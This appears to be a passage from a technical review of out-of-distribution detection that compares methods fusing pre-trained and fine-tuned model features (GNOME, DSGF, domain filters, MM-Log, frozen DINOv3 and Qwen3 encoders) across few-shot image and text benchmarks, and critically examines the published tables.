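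Real distances are probably correlated, because both models process the same text. With a correlation of 0.5, an input that is unusual in only one model would need a distance 2.85 standard deviations above average in that model for the mean to flag it. The maximum is therefore more attractive when the two models tend to detect different inputs, and the mean is more attractive when both tend to find the same inputs somewhat unusual.

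Chen and colleagues used equal weights because the builder of a detector normally has no OOD examples to tune them on. They suggest training the weights if the builder knows the likely type of OOD input.

### The conflict over concatenation

Chen and colleagues also tried combining the features themselves, by concatenating or averaging them. FPR@95 rose by about 20 points under one type of shift and improved slightly under the other. Both results are labelled "semantic shift" in the paper, so one must be non-semantic shift, but the appendix has no table for these tests to show which. The documentation for the public code, *Code for OOD Detection Research in NLP*, covers standardising and the choice of mean or minimum (the minimum of two familiarity scores corresponds to the maximum distance), but it has no command for joining features.

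How far this result conflicts with DSGF depends on whether concatenation's 20-point loss was on non-semantic shift or on new classes. The loss appears to be relative to GNOME. If it was on non-semantic shift, concatenation had an FPR@95 of about 57%, which is still 24 points better than the fine-tuned model alone. Dong and colleagues compare DSGF mainly with the fine-tuned model alone, so both studies could be right. If the loss was on new classes, concatenation had an FPR@95 of about 56%, compared with 34% for the fine-tuned model. Adding the pre-trained features would then have made detection much worse, and the two studies would conflict.

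The first reading seems slightly more likely. If the two sets of features are uncorrelated, the squared Mahalanobis distance on the joined features is the sum of the two separate squared distances, without standardising. The unstandardised average in the table above was also worse on non-semantic shift and better on new classes. But features from two versions of one model are probably correlated, so this is weak evidence.

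Several differences between the studies could explain a real conflict:

- **The score.** Chen and colleagues focus on Mahalanobis distance, while DSGF trains a linear layer on the joined features or uses nearest neighbours. The linear layer can give more weight to the features that separate the classes. Mahalanobis distance instead gives the most weight to directions in which ID examples vary least, and concatenation creates many of these wherever the two models nearly agree. Nearest neighbours need no covariance matrix, so they avoid this problem.
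- **The amount of data.** Fine-tuning on thousands of texts can move the features a long way from where they started. Two images per class may move them much less, particularly with adapters or prompt tokens, so the two blocks would be more alike. More data also makes the covariance easier to estimate, although SST-2 has only 4.5 training texts for each of the 1,536 joined features.
- **The original features.** Unlike RoBERTa, the vision transformer in DSGF was pre-trained with class labels, so its original features may help with new classes as well as foreign inputs.

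No study has varied these factors one at a time. A direct test would apply GNOME and concatenation to the same images, with the same score and number of shots.

### Using the original model as a filter

Yang and colleagues use the two models in turn. Their domain filter measures the distance from a new image to its 50th nearest training image in DINOv2's original features. If this distance is greater than the 99th percentile of the same distance among the training images, the filter rejects the image as OOD. Otherwise, the image goes to a second detector, which uses the features or logits of the fine-tuned model.

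The table gives average FPR@95 over the same ten single-domain image collections as before. ReAct caps unusually large features before computing a logit score.

| Fine-tuned network and second detector | New classes, without / with filter | Other domains, without / with filter |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, nearest neighbour | 64.4% / 64.3% | 25.8% / 2.5% |
| ResNet-50, ReAct | 71.9% / 72.3% | 47.7% / 4.1% |
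| ResNet-50, Mahalanobis | 59.9% / 60.0% | 16.2% / 11.8% |
| DINOv2, nearest neighbour | 61.9% / 65.2% | 25.4% / 3.2% |
| DINOv2, Mahalanobis | 62.5% / 62.1% | 18.5% / 2.9% |

The filter removed most errors on other domains in four of the five cases and made little difference to the average for new classes. The gain was about as large when the classifier was a fine-tuned copy of DINOv2, the network used in the filter, as when it was a ResNet-50. With ResNet-50, some of the gain might have come from DINOv2 being a better model. The filter can also separate two specialised domains. With slides of colon tissue as the ID data, it cut ReAct's FPR@95 on chest X-rays from 41.0% to 0.4%.

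With ResNet-50 on food, FPR@95 for other domains was 39.1% with Mahalanobis distance as the second detector and 2.3% with nearest neighbours. This gap is odd, because an image from another domain that fails the filter should stay rejected whatever the second detector is. One possible cause is the way the software merges the two decisions into a single score.

Averages also hide large changes on individual collections. For butterflies, with DINOv2 and nearest neighbours, the filter cut FPR@95 on other domains from 48.7% to 0.8% but raised it from 77.6% to 87.5% on unseen species. A filter can cause such an increase by rejecting familiar images. If it rejects 1% of them, the second detector must accept 96% of the rest for 95% to pass overall. If it rejects 4%, the second detector must accept 99%, and so accepts many more unseen species too.

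With ResNet-50, however, FPR@95 on unseen butterflies improved from 67.0% to 56.5%. The filter can't have caused this improvement, because the original features accept 93% of unseen butterflies even at a stricter threshold. Different settings for the second detector may be responsible. Yang and colleagues chose the detectors' settings partly with validation images from Tiny ImageNet, which is also one of the out-of-domain test collections, so the results may be slightly optimistic.

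### The case against averaging

Yang and colleagues argue that averaging the scores would make the fine-tuned model weaken the detection of images from other domains, and the original model weaken the detection of new classes. They did not test an average, but GNOME's results on text give an idea of the loss in performance, which was seven and two points of FPR@95. The loss could be larger for images because the original model performs much better on them. Its FPR@95 was 0.9% on images from other domains, compared with 29.9% for non-semantic shift in text.

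The filter is closely related to the maximum rule. Both flag an input if either model finds it unusual enough, but the maximum uses the same threshold for both standardised distances, while the filter sets a stricter one for rejecting an input with the original model. Under the same normal assumptions as before, the filter rejects anything above 2.33 in the original features, and the second detector then rejects anything above 1.75 in the fine-tuned ones. Averaging can disagree with this in both directions:

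| Image | Original distance | Fine-tuned distance | Average (threshold 1.16) | Filter, then fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car park | 3.0 | −1.0 | 1.0, accepted | rejected by the filter |
| Slightly odd moth | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5, flagged | accepted by both |

The car park is clearly out of distribution, but its fine-tuned features are very typical, which lowers its average score. The moth is slightly unusual under both models, and only averaging the scores combines the two pieces of evidence.

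A filter therefore needs an original model that separates foreign inputs from ID data almost completely. The original model did so for most of the image collections, but not for all the text. With Wikipedia comments as the ID data, it accepted 74% of tweets at a threshold that accepted 95% of comments. A filter that accepted 99% of comments would accept at least as many tweets. The fine-tuned model accepted 96% of tweets at its own threshold. GNOME did little better, with an FPR@95 of 85.9%.

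### False alarms and the Rock dataset

The filter rejects about 1% of familiar images regardless of the second detector. In 10,000 photographs of known moths, that is about 100 false alarms, and the second detector adds its own. Raising the percentile reduces the filter's false alarms but lets more foreign images through. For ResNet-50 with nearest neighbours, average FPR@95 on other domains rose from 2.2% at the 98th percentile to 2.5% at the 99th and 7.7% at the 99.9th.

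These averages exclude the Rock collection, where the filter largely failed. With ResNet-50 and nearest neighbours, it lowered FPR@95 on other domains only from 61.8% to 52.5%. The collection has about 2,000 images, including close-ups of minerals, rock formations in the landscape and a kitchen with a marble countertop. Because the threshold is set at the 99th percentile, it depends on the most unusual 1% of training images, and a couple of dozen pictures like the kitchen can raise it a lot. The threshold was about 1.78 for rocks, compared with 1.08 for food and 0.47 for colon tissue.

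The original features were not the problem, because on their own they had an FPR@95 of only 6.6% on the same foreign images, with the threshold set to accept 95% of ID test images. Lowering the filter's percentile to 98 cut the two-stage detector's FPR@95 to 27.9% but doubled the filter's false alarms. Yang and colleagues recommend checking whether such a collection covers a single domain. Removing the kitchen from the training set might work better than changing the percentile.

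### Matching the rule to the expected shift

| Expected OOD inputs | Rule with the best support | Evidence (FPR@95) |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign kinds of input only | Original model alone | 29.9%, against 36.9% for GNOME |
| New classes of the same kind only | One or two fine-tuned models | 33.9% or 30.8%, against 36.1% for GNOME |
| New classes and obviously foreign inputs | Filter, then fine-tuned model | Other domains from 25.8% to 2.5%, new classes unchanged |
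| Less obvious foreign inputs, or both shifts in the same input | Standardised average | 26.0% on SST-2, against 35.8% and 48.8% for the single models |

In experiments by Uppaal and colleagues, the original features were almost perfect across domains and worst within a single domain, which supports the first two rows. The last two rows are less certain because no study has compared a filter with an average on the same data.

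The choice also depends on whether the system should reject familiar classes in an unfamiliar setting. The filter assumes that every ID input comes from the training domain. If all the training photographs show moths on a white sheet, it may reject a known species on tree bark before the fine-tuned model scores it. A system that averages the two scores can still accept that moth if its fine-tuned features are typical enough. Chen and colleagues defend rejecting such inputs when mistakes have serious consequences, because accuracy often falls under non-semantic shift.

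Neither method has been tested with few shots, and both would need changes. With two photographs for each of 100 moth species, the 50th nearest neighbour is a quarter of the way through the training set, and about two photographs determine the 99th percentile. A single nearest neighbour would be better for the filter. Using one in GNOME too would avoid the need for covariance matrices, and Chen and colleagues got similar results when they combined nearest-neighbour scores instead of Mahalanobis distances. GNOME would still need ID examples outside the training set to estimate its means and standard deviations.

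The second model may also be too weak to help at two shots. In Dong and colleagues' CIFAR-100 tests, full fine-tuning made detection worse even though the OOD inputs were mostly new classes. An equal average would give the weaker model half the influence, and a filter would rely on it alone to find the new classes. Training the second model with adapters or prompt tokens would be safer than full fine-tuning.

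## How few labelled examples does the fused detector need?

Two labelled images per class are enough when unfamiliar inputs look very different from the training images. When they are new classes that look similar to the training images, detection keeps improving well beyond two shots. Fusion helps a fully fine-tuned model most at two and four shots, but mainly because full fine-tuning does so much damage there. On ImageNet-1k, a linear probe on a single unchanged model beats the fused version of a fully fine-tuned model at every shot count from 2 to 16.

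### What the benchmark covers

Dong and colleagues tested combinations of four ID datasets, five training-set sizes (2, 4, 8 and 16 images per class, and the full set), four tuning methods and six scores. The scores are energy, entropy, variance, maximum softmax probability, maximum logit and nearest neighbour.

| ID data | Classes | Labelled images at 2 shots | OOD data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 1,000 | 2,000 | iNaturalist plants, SUN, Places, textures |
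| Food-101 | 101 | 202 | the same four |
| Oxford-PETS | 37 | 74 | the same four |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 200 | Tiny-ImageNet |

SUN and Places contain images of scenes. For a classifier of food or pets, all four of the larger OOD collections differ from the ID data in the kind of image as well as in class. The difference is less obvious for ImageNet-1k, because its thousand classes include many kinds of outdoor photographs, and a picture from Places can look much like an ImageNet picture.

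With prompt tokens, fusion, the entropy score and two labelled images per class, AUROC on Food-101 was at least 99.0% for each of the four OOD collections. On ImageNet-1k it was 99.0% for plants, 89.0% for textures, 85.6% for SUN and 81.8% for Places. Using 16 images per class raised AUROC for Places to 86.0% but left it at 99.0% for plants. The number of examples needed therefore depends on the OOD inputs at least as much as on the detector.

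Testing CIFAR-100 against Tiny-ImageNet mainly shows whether a detector can recognise new classes. Dong and colleagues shrank the Tiny-ImageNet pictures to CIFAR-100's size of 32 by 32 pixels so that a detector could not separate the two by resolution. But the datasets share some classes, such as chimpanzees and lawn mowers, and Dong and colleagues do not mention removing them in their description of the data. Some answers counted as errors on this pair may therefore be correct.

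### The gain over full fine-tuning

The table shows the mean AUROC of the six scores for a fully fine-tuned model alone and after fusion with the original model. For the first three datasets, this mean also covers the four OOD collections.

| ID data | 2 shots | 4 shots | 8 shots | 16 shots | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 73.6% → 81.1% | 80.6% → 86.0% | 85.4% → 87.1% | 86.1% → 87.6% | 88.7% → 90.9% |
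| Food-101 | 92.3% → 98.6% | 95.7% → 98.8% | 96.9% → 99.4% | 98.7% → 99.5% | 98.3% → 99.2% |
| Oxford-PETS | 90.7% → 99.9% | 93.6% → 99.8% | 98.3% → 99.9% | 99.5% → 100.0% | 99.9% → 100.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.0% → 65.2% | 66.1% → 70.2% | 71.8% → 74.6% | 75.6% → 76.7% | 81.6% → 82.8% |

On every dataset, the gain is largest at two shots, where it is between five and nine points, and much smaller by 16 shots. It shrinks because the fine-tuned model alone performs better with more examples. On Oxford-PETS, there is almost nothing left to gain at 16 shots. On ImageNet-1k, the gain rises again slightly, from 1.5 points at 16 shots to 2.2 with all the data.

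The gain also depends on the score, especially with more shots. At two shots on ImageNet-1k, all six scores improved by between 6.8 and 8.7 points. At 16 shots, maximum logit still gained 3.6 points and energy 3.2, but entropy gained 1.2, variance and maximum probability each gained less than one, and nearest neighbour did not improve. At two shots on the pets, maximum probability rose from 85.9% to 99.8%. Nearest neighbour could hardly improve because it already reached 99.9% with the fine-tuned features.

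CIFAR-100 shows the opposite pattern. At two shots, fusion improved nearest neighbour by ten points (61.2% to 71.3%) and the five logit scores by three to five points. But the original model also reaches about 71% with nearest neighbour without any fine-tuning, so fusion only repaired the damage from fine-tuning. On ImageNet-1k it repaired only part of that damage, with a nearest-neighbour AUROC of 83.1% for the fused features at two shots, compared with 85.9% for the original features alone.

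Fusion also improved ID accuracy, but the gains varied widely between datasets. At two shots, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 78.7% on the pets but only from 54.9% to 55.3% on ImageNet-1k. On Food-101 it rose from 27.1% to 41.1%, so the fused detector still misclassified most images.

### The comparison with a linear probe

Someone with two images per class has no reason to start from full fine-tuning, the weakest of the four ways of tuning at that size. Linear probing is the natural alternative because it needs only one model. Dong and colleagues include it in their benchmark but compare DSGF mainly with the unfused version of each tuned model. Their summary table allows the comparison. At two shots on ImageNet-1k, the linear probe's six AUROCs, in the order in which the scores appear above, average

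$$\frac{87.59+87.82+87.37+86.76+87.44+85.89}{6}=87.1\%.$$

The same calculation for the fused, fully fine-tuned model gives

$$\frac{76.29+83.06+82.19+81.15+81.06+83.09}{6}=81.1\%.$$

The linear probe is six points ahead, and it wins on each of the six scores. At four shots the summary table gives it 89.4%, compared with 86.0% for the fused model. One of the entries behind the 89.4% (91.80% for variance) looks like a misprint, since the results for the separate OOD collections average 89.80%. The next table uses those separate results throughout, which lowers the probe's four-shot average to 89.1%. It shows mean AUROC on ImageNet-1k, with each tuned model alone and then fused:

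| Images per class | Linear probe | Full fine-tuning | Adapters | Prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.1% | 73.6% / 81.1% | 86.0% / 88.0% | 86.9% / 88.2% |
| 4 | 89.1% | 80.6% / 86.0% | 89.4% / 90.0% | 88.1% / 89.4% |
| 8 | 89.8% | 85.4% / 87.1% | 89.9% / 90.6% | 87.7% / 89.5% |
| 16 | 90.0% | 86.1% / 87.6% | 90.3% / 91.0% | 89.5% / 90.4% |
| All | 90.0% | 88.7% / 90.9% | 89.1% / 89.9% | 89.3% / 90.6% |

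On Food-101 at two shots, the linear probe scores 98.6% in the summary table, tying with the fused, fully fine-tuned model. On the separate OOD collections, it scores 99.2%, slightly ahead of the fused model. On the pets dataset, it scores 99.7%, against 99.9% for fusion.

The headline gain of 7.6 points on ImageNet-1k mostly measures how much of the original model's ability fusion can recover after full fine-tuning has damaged it, not the benefit of having a second model. Adapters and prompt tokens give a better case for fusion because they do much less damage. At two shots, fusion adds 2.1 points for adapters and 1.3 for prompt tokens, which puts both about one point above the linear probe. The fused adapters stay 0.8 to 0.9 points ahead of the probe at 4, 8 and 16 shots, while the fused prompt tokens fall slightly behind it at 8.

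A one-point difference in AUROC can correspond to a larger difference in false positive rate at a practical threshold. Averaged over the six scores at two shots, FPR@95 was 50.3% for the linear probe, 45.2% for fused prompt tokens, 45.6% for fused adapters and 65.2% for fused full fine-tuning. Fused prompt tokens and adapters therefore improve on the linear probe by about five points, which is useful, but even the best of these detectors accepts nearly half of the OOD images.

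Going from two to four images per class raises the linear probe's AUROC by two points, twice the gain from adding the second model at two shots. For a moth collection, the choice is between paying an expert to identify two more specimens of each species and running a second network on every photograph. The extra labels also help the probe name familiar species, raising its ID accuracy from 64.0% to 68.7%. Prompt tokens nearly match that accuracy with two shots, reaching 67.6% without fusion and 68.0% with it.

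The comparison may slightly favour fusion. Dong and colleagues used the same learning rate and weight decay for every linear probe, whatever the dataset or number of shots, but several settings for the fused detectors, which may therefore have been better tuned.

### New classes on CIFAR-100

CIFAR-100 should be the best test of whether fine-tuned features add something that a linear probe lacks, because fine-tuning ought to help with new classes. However, the published CIFAR-100 figures are unreliable for every kind of tuning except full fine-tuning. The summary table's linear-probing row appears in the detailed table as adapters, and its adapter row appears there as prompt tokens. The detailed table's own six linear-probing results at four shots rise from 72.79% to 77.79% in steps of exactly one point. Real measurements are unlikely to do that, so the values look as if a spreadsheet's autofill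 produced them.

Some conclusions hold under either set of labels. At two shots, the linear probe averages 66.4% or 68.6%, both above the 65.2% of fused full fine-tuning. At 16 shots, the probe averages 77.5% or 72.2%, both below the 81.1% of the best fused detector, which the detailed table labels as prompt tokens. But the same tuned model reaches 80.3% without fusion, so most of its advantage over the probe comes from tuning.

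The best fused detector on CIFAR-100 improves from 72.0% at two shots to 76.5% at four, 80.0% at eight, 81.1% at 16 and 83.8% with all 500 images per class. Two shots are not enough, but eight give about two thirds of the improvement from two shots to the full training set. Fusion has little effect on these scores. It adds 1.9 points at two shots, subtracts 0.1 at four and adds 0.7 at both eight and 16.

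The conflicting table labels also affect the comparison between the original model and full fine-tuning. Under the summary table's labels, full fine-tuning overtakes the original features only with all the data. Under the detailed table's labels, the original features' nearest-neighbour AUROC rises only from 70.5% at two shots to 74.0% with all the data, and full fine-tuning has overtaken them by the eight-shot setting. Dong and colleagues describe the original model's result as about 71%, which fits the detailed table better. If that table is right, full fine-tuning needs far fewer examples to outperform the original model on new classes.

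### Where fusion makes detection worse

Fusion occasionally lowers AUROC, most often with the nearest-neighbour score. The few-shot results on ImageNet-1k allow 288 comparisons between a tuned model and its fused version, covering three tuning methods, four shot counts, four OOD datasets and six scores. AUROC fell in 18 of them: 11 of the 48 that use the nearest-neighbour score and 7 of the 240 that use the other five scores.

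The clearest example for full fine-tuning is SUN at 16 shots, where the nearest-neighbour AUROC fell from 84.60% to 83.57% and FPR@95 rose from 64.2% to 69.8%. The largest fall in AUROC was 1.7 points, for adapters against textures at four shots, also with nearest neighbour. The nearest-neighbour score has no weights to learn, so it can't learn to rely less on the weaker set of features, as a classification layer can.

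AUROC can also hold steady or improve while performance worsens at the threshold a user would set. With full fine-tuning and eight shots, fusion raised the nearest-neighbour AUROC on SUN slightly, from 82.0% to 82.3%, but FPR@95 worsened from 67.8% to 72.7%. With two shots and the energy score, AUROC on textures barely changed, at 74%, while FPR@95 rose from 86.2% to 92.4%.

Fusion can also lower ID accuracy. With adapters on ImageNet-1k, accuracy fell by about half a point at both 8 and 16 shots. With full fine-tuning, fusion improved accuracy at every shot count on all four datasets.

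### How much could be chance

Dong and colleagues report no random seeds or error bars. This omission matters more with two images per class than with hundreds, because an unusual pair of photographs can misrepresent a whole class. In the five-shot text experiments by Talur and colleagues, results on two of the datasets typically varied by about three points or more between training samples.

The gain over full fine-tuning at two shots is probably real, since it appears on four datasets and is larger than that variation. But the number of results makes it look more certain than it is. On each ID dataset, the six scores and the different OOD collections all test the same fine-tuned model, so an unlucky choice of training images would affect them all.

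The advantage of about one point over the linear probe is much less secure. Prompt tokens without fusion did slightly worse at eight shots than at four (87.7% against 88.1%), so differences of this size can go in the wrong direction. Chance should matter least on ImageNet-1k, where two shots still means 2,000 images and unusual examples partly cancel out, and more on the pets dataset, where two shots means only 74 images.

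No independent group appears to have published a replication of DSGF. The closest work is a later application of DSGF to plant disease, which has the same first author.

### Healthy and diseased leaves

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing anomaly detection in plant disease recognition with knowledge ensemble*, trained classifiers on healthy leaves from 12 crops and tested whether they could flag 26 categories of diseased leaf as unknown. The pictures come from PlantVillage and have clean, uniform backgrounds, so the shift is mostly semantic. The task is harder because a diseased peach leaf, for example, is still a peach leaf. In the two-shot setting, the training set has two images per crop, or 24 in total.

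Their method joins scores instead of features. For ordinary image models it averages three familiarity scores: one from the fine-tuned model's logits, one from nearest neighbours in its features and one from nearest neighbours in the original features. Each is first rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The results below are for a fully fine-tuned vision transformer with the energy score:

| Images per class | AUROC, alone / fused | FPR@95, alone / fused |
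|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.3% / 93.1% | 72.4% / 34.4% |
| 4 | 83.3% / 95.4% | 68.1% / 27.1% |
| 8 | 94.9% / 98.1% | 26.5% / 10.4% |
| 16 | 95.7% / 98.3% | 21.9% / 7.8% |
| All | 98.6% / 99.6% | 6.1% / 1.7% |

As with DSGF, the gain is largest at two shots. But the fused detector adds both the original features and the fine-tuned model's nearest neighbours, and the table does not separate their contributions. For adapters at two shots with the maximum logit, adding only the original features' score gave an AUROC of 93.7%. Adding the fine-tuned features' score as well gave 94.4%.

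The results for CLIP allow a cleaner comparison, apparently by accident. For CLIP, the method averages only the two nearest-neighbour scores from the image features. Two of the tuning methods, CoOp and CoCoOp, train only the text side, so the "fine-tuned" image features are the same as the original ones. Their fused results are identical to each other at every shot count, because both are simply the original image encoder with nearest neighbours. Two other methods do change the image features, by training either visual prompts or visual and text prompts together. This table gives FPR@95:

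| Images per class | Original image features | Fused with visual prompts | Fused with visual and text prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.5% | 38.2% | 28.0% |
| 4 | 35.2% | 21.7% | 16.2% |
| 8 | 29.4% | 15.1% | 9.1% |
| 16 | 23.5% | 9.4% | 7.1% |
| All | 9.8% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

Tuning helps somewhat at two shots and a good deal more from four shots up. This is better evidence for using tuned features than anything in the DSGF benchmark, because the baseline is an undamaged model and the OOD inputs are hard. It does not prove that both models are necessary, because Dong and colleagues report no result for nearest neighbours in the tuned image features alone, which might do just as well.

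Fusion helped much less on photographs taken in the field. On cotton leaves with four known and two unknown conditions, it raised the two-shot AUROC of the fully fine-tuned transformer from 77.0% to 79.1% with the energy score. For every kind of tuning, FPR@95 was still above 70% at two shots, about 50% at 16 shots, and between 12% and 16% with all the data. According to the paper, the method may need further work before anyone relies on it in agriculture.

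Like the DSGF benchmark, the plant study has no error bars, and its results show why they are needed. With a fully fine-tuned convolutional network, an older type of image model, the unfused detector's AUROC on PlantVillage fell from 88.2% at eight shots to 74.2% at 16. The fused detector's AUROC also fell, from 97.5% to 94.0%. The paper attributes such reversals to the random choice of training images and to unstable training. If so, chance can change a single result by as much as the gain from fusion. The same part of the benchmark also has a copying error, with the unfused results for prompt tokens identical to those for full fine-tuning.

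Neither study covers medical images or a wildlife classifier. The iNaturalist plants in the DSGF benchmark serve only as OOD inputs.

### One to 32 shots with CLIP

Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Raw Similarity*, also combine original and tuned features, but with repeated runs and on both the image and text sides of CLIP. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its feature vector with a text vector for each class, such as the vector for "a photo of a" followed by the class name. Their method, MM-Log, keeps the original image vector $z_0$ and text vector $t_0$, and trains adapted versions $z_a$ and $t_a$ on a few labelled images. All four have length one. The logit for each class is

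$$(z_0+z_a)^\top(t_0+t_a)=z_0^\top t_0+z_0^\top t_a+z_a^\top t_0+z_a^\top t_a.$$

The first and last terms are the ordinary logits of the original and adapted models. The two middle terms each compare an original vector with an adapted one. Training applies a single classification loss to the whole sum, and the energy score then separates ID from OOD inputs.

With ImageNet-1k as the ID data, Tamang and colleagues tested different combinations of these terms on the same four OOD collections as in the DSGF benchmark. The averages cover three random seeds:

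| Terms in the logit | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| Original image, original text | 90.7% | 42.6% |
| Adapted image, adapted text | 89.7% | 45.9% |
| Sum of these two | 90.0% | 46.6% |
| Both images, adapted text | 94.6% | 21.4% |
| All four terms | 95.7% | 18.5% |

Adding the two models' separate logits was no better than using the original model alone. Comparing both image vectors with the adapted text vectors halved FPR@95. That version closely resembles DSGF's classification layer, except that the original and adapted image features must share one set of class weights. This result supports training one classifier on both sets of features instead of adding the outputs of two. The original image vector was not tested alone with the adapted text vectors. That setup would need only one image encoder, and it could account for much of the gain.

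The paper also gives a mathematical argument for why the sum should help. If the original and adapted image vectors are at an angle $\alpha$, their sum has length $2\cos(\alpha/2)$, so the logit cannot exceed $4\cos(\alpha/2)$. This limit is 4 at 0° and 2.83 at 90°. An input whose two vectors are far apart in angle therefore can't receive the highest scores, however confident the adapted model is.

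The guarantee of separation holds only if every image vector of a familiar input is within some angle $\epsilon$ of every text vector for its class, and the models disagree by more than $2\epsilon$ on the unfamiliar input. In CLIP, even a matching image and text typically have a cosine of only about 0.3, an angle of roughly 73°. The two image vectors of the unfamiliar input would then have to be more than 145° apart, so the table is better evidence for the method than this guarantee is.

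Tamang and colleagues trained MM-Log with 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32 images per class, using versions of CLIP with 16-pixel and 32-pixel image patches. ID accuracy rose steadily with the number of images, but detection was best at 1 and 16 images per class. They attribute this to a tension between fitting the ID classes and preserving the original features. That could explain a steady decline, but it doesn't obviously explain a second peak at 16. Random variation is another possible explanation, since FPR@95 had a standard deviation of four points across the three seeds in their main results.

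The good one-shot results do not show that DSGF needs only a single image per class, because MM-Log also receives the name of every class, and CLIP has learned what many of those names look like from hundreds of millions of captions. Class names help much less when the classes are specialised. On the PlantVillage leaves, CLIP with class names and no labelled images reached an AUROC of only 58.5% and identified about half of the diseased peach leaves as healthy cherry leaves.

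## Can a single model do as well as two?

On ImageNet-1k, several detectors that use only one network do better than DSGF, and a version of CLIP trained on no labelled images for the task roughly matches it. But most of these detectors start from models pre-trained on much larger datasets, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of a second model. Single models also do much worse when the new classes closely resemble the training classes.

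### Leaving a stronger model frozen

The simplest alternative is to skip fine-tuning and start from better features. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, tested this with two detectors that need no labels. The first treats all ID inputs as a single class, computes one mean and one covariance matrix from their features, and measures a new input's Mahalanobis distance from that mean.

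The second, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model on the frozen features to learn how their density changes from place to place. If $s(z)$ is the gradient of the log-density at the feature vector $z$, the detector computes

$$T(z)=\frac{\lVert s(z)\rVert^2}{\kappa(z)}, \qquad \kappa(z)=-\operatorname{tr}\big(\nabla s(z)\big).$$

For a standard normal distribution in $d$ dimensions, $T$ is $\lVert z\rVert^2/d$. Most vectors drawn from that distribution have a squared length close to $d$, so their $T$ is close to 1. The vector at the centre has the highest density, but its $T$ is 0, and almost no sampled vectors lie there. ReSCOPED flags inputs whose $T$ is unusual compared with the training data.

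Barkley and colleagues applied both detectors to three sizes of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, and three sizes of the language model Qwen3. The table gives AUROC:

| ID data / OOD data | Detector | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis | 86.4% | 92.3% | 97.0% |
| | ReSCOPED | 86.4% | 91.9% | 96.9% |
| ImageNet-200 / similar new classes | Mahalanobis | 70.7% | 79.7% | 88.7% |
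| | ReSCOPED | 61.4% | 83.4% | 88.2% |
| CLINC150 / other requests | Mahalanobis | 85.6% | 86.7% | 90.3% |
| | ReSCOPED | 85.6% | 86.1% | 90.0% |
| SST / other text collections | Mahalanobis | 93.9% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| | ReSCOPED | 76.4% | 87.6% | 94.9% |

With the largest models, the two detectors differ by at most half a point. The Mahalanobis detector is then the obvious choice, since ReSCOPED requires training its own network and adds about 5 milliseconds per input for the largest Qwen3 model.

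But a newer or larger model is not always better. On SST, the much older BERT reached 96.5% with Mahalanobis distance, more than any Qwen3 model. At the medium size, DINOv2 scored 95.2% on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, while DINOv3 scored 92.3%.

Fine-tuning may still be useful. On CLINC150, further training on the ID texts raised BERT's best AUROC from 81.5% to 82.1%. Even the smallest frozen Qwen3 model scored higher than that, but Barkley and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning would improve Qwen3 too.

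### New classes from the same domain

In earlier tests, frozen features did worst when the OOD inputs were unseen classes from the training domain. Barkley and colleagues' tests partly cover this case. CIFAR-100 contains the same kind of small photographs as CIFAR-10, and CLINC150's OOD requests resemble its ID requests. The new classes for ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1k, come from NINCO and from SSB-hard, a set of 980 classes chosen to be hard to tell from ImageNet's.

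But none of these tests has a training set as narrow as 100 species of moth. CIFAR-10 includes aeroplanes, ships and frogs, so a new class can be unfamiliar in many ways. Detection is harder when new classes resemble the ID classes. In *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied nearest neighbours to frozen DINOv2 features, using 1,000 random classes from OpenImages, a large photograph collection, as ID data. FPR@95 was 8.2% for another 1,000 random classes and 17.2% for classes from the same broad categories as the ID classes. For unseen butterfly species, the frozen DINOv2 model in Yang and colleagues' tests had an FPR@95 of 93.0%.

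Label-free detectors also aren't necessarily few-shot. Barkley and colleagues fitted theirs to whole training sets, which for CIFAR-10 means 50,000 images. Two photographs of each of 100 moth species are far too few to fit a detector to the large DINOv3 model's 1,024 features. Checking that extra photographs show only known species takes nearly as much expertise as labelling them.

### General and specialised encoders

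In the one wildlife comparison, a model pre-trained on animals did worse than a model with general features, though it might be expected to do better if general features separate similar species poorly. *Improving Wildlife Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Muthivhi, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2025) used buffalo, elephants, lions, leopards and rhinos as the ID classes, and images of impalas, zebras, cheetahs, giraffes, wildebeest and hippos as the OOD data.

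They froze four encoders and trained a small classifier on the features of each. One encoder was a vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet, and the other three were trained on wildlife or other biological images. The F1 score in the table measures classification quality on the five known species, with 1 being perfect.

| Frozen encoder | F1 score | AUROC, nearest neighbours | AUROC, maximum softmax probability |
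|---|---|---|---|
| SpeciesNet | 0.49 | 55.7% | 52.3% |
| MegaClassifier | 0.83 | 60.7% | 55.6% |
| BioClip | 0.82 | 65.9% | 63.5% |
| ImageNet transformer | 0.90 | 73.7% | 74.4% |

Muthivhi and colleagues conclude that general features are better for wildlife. The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table, because the encoders also differ in architecture and training method. SpeciesNet's result is particularly odd, because the model was trained on over 60 million images and can identify about 2,000 kinds of animal, yet the new classifier recognised only 8% of lions using its features. A problem with extracting the features or preparing the images seems more likely than SpeciesNet having failed to learn to recognise lions.

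The best detector used the ImageNet features and reached an AUROC of 82.4%. That is modest for telling zebras and hippos from the Big Five, especially with about 79,000 labelled training images. ImageNet-1k has classes for zebras, cheetahs, impalas and hippos, so a frozen general model could do worse on rarer animals.

### Fine-tuning a strong model with less damage

Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned DINOv2 on the full ImageNet-1k training set. They report that this made detection worse, but their figures are mixed. With nearest neighbours, FPR@95 changed as follows:

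| OOD data | Frozen | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 3.0% | 5.7% |
| Places | 42.8% | 43.3% |
| SUN | 36.0% | 36.4% |
| Textures | 35.3% | 28.0% |
| Average | 29.3% | 28.3% |

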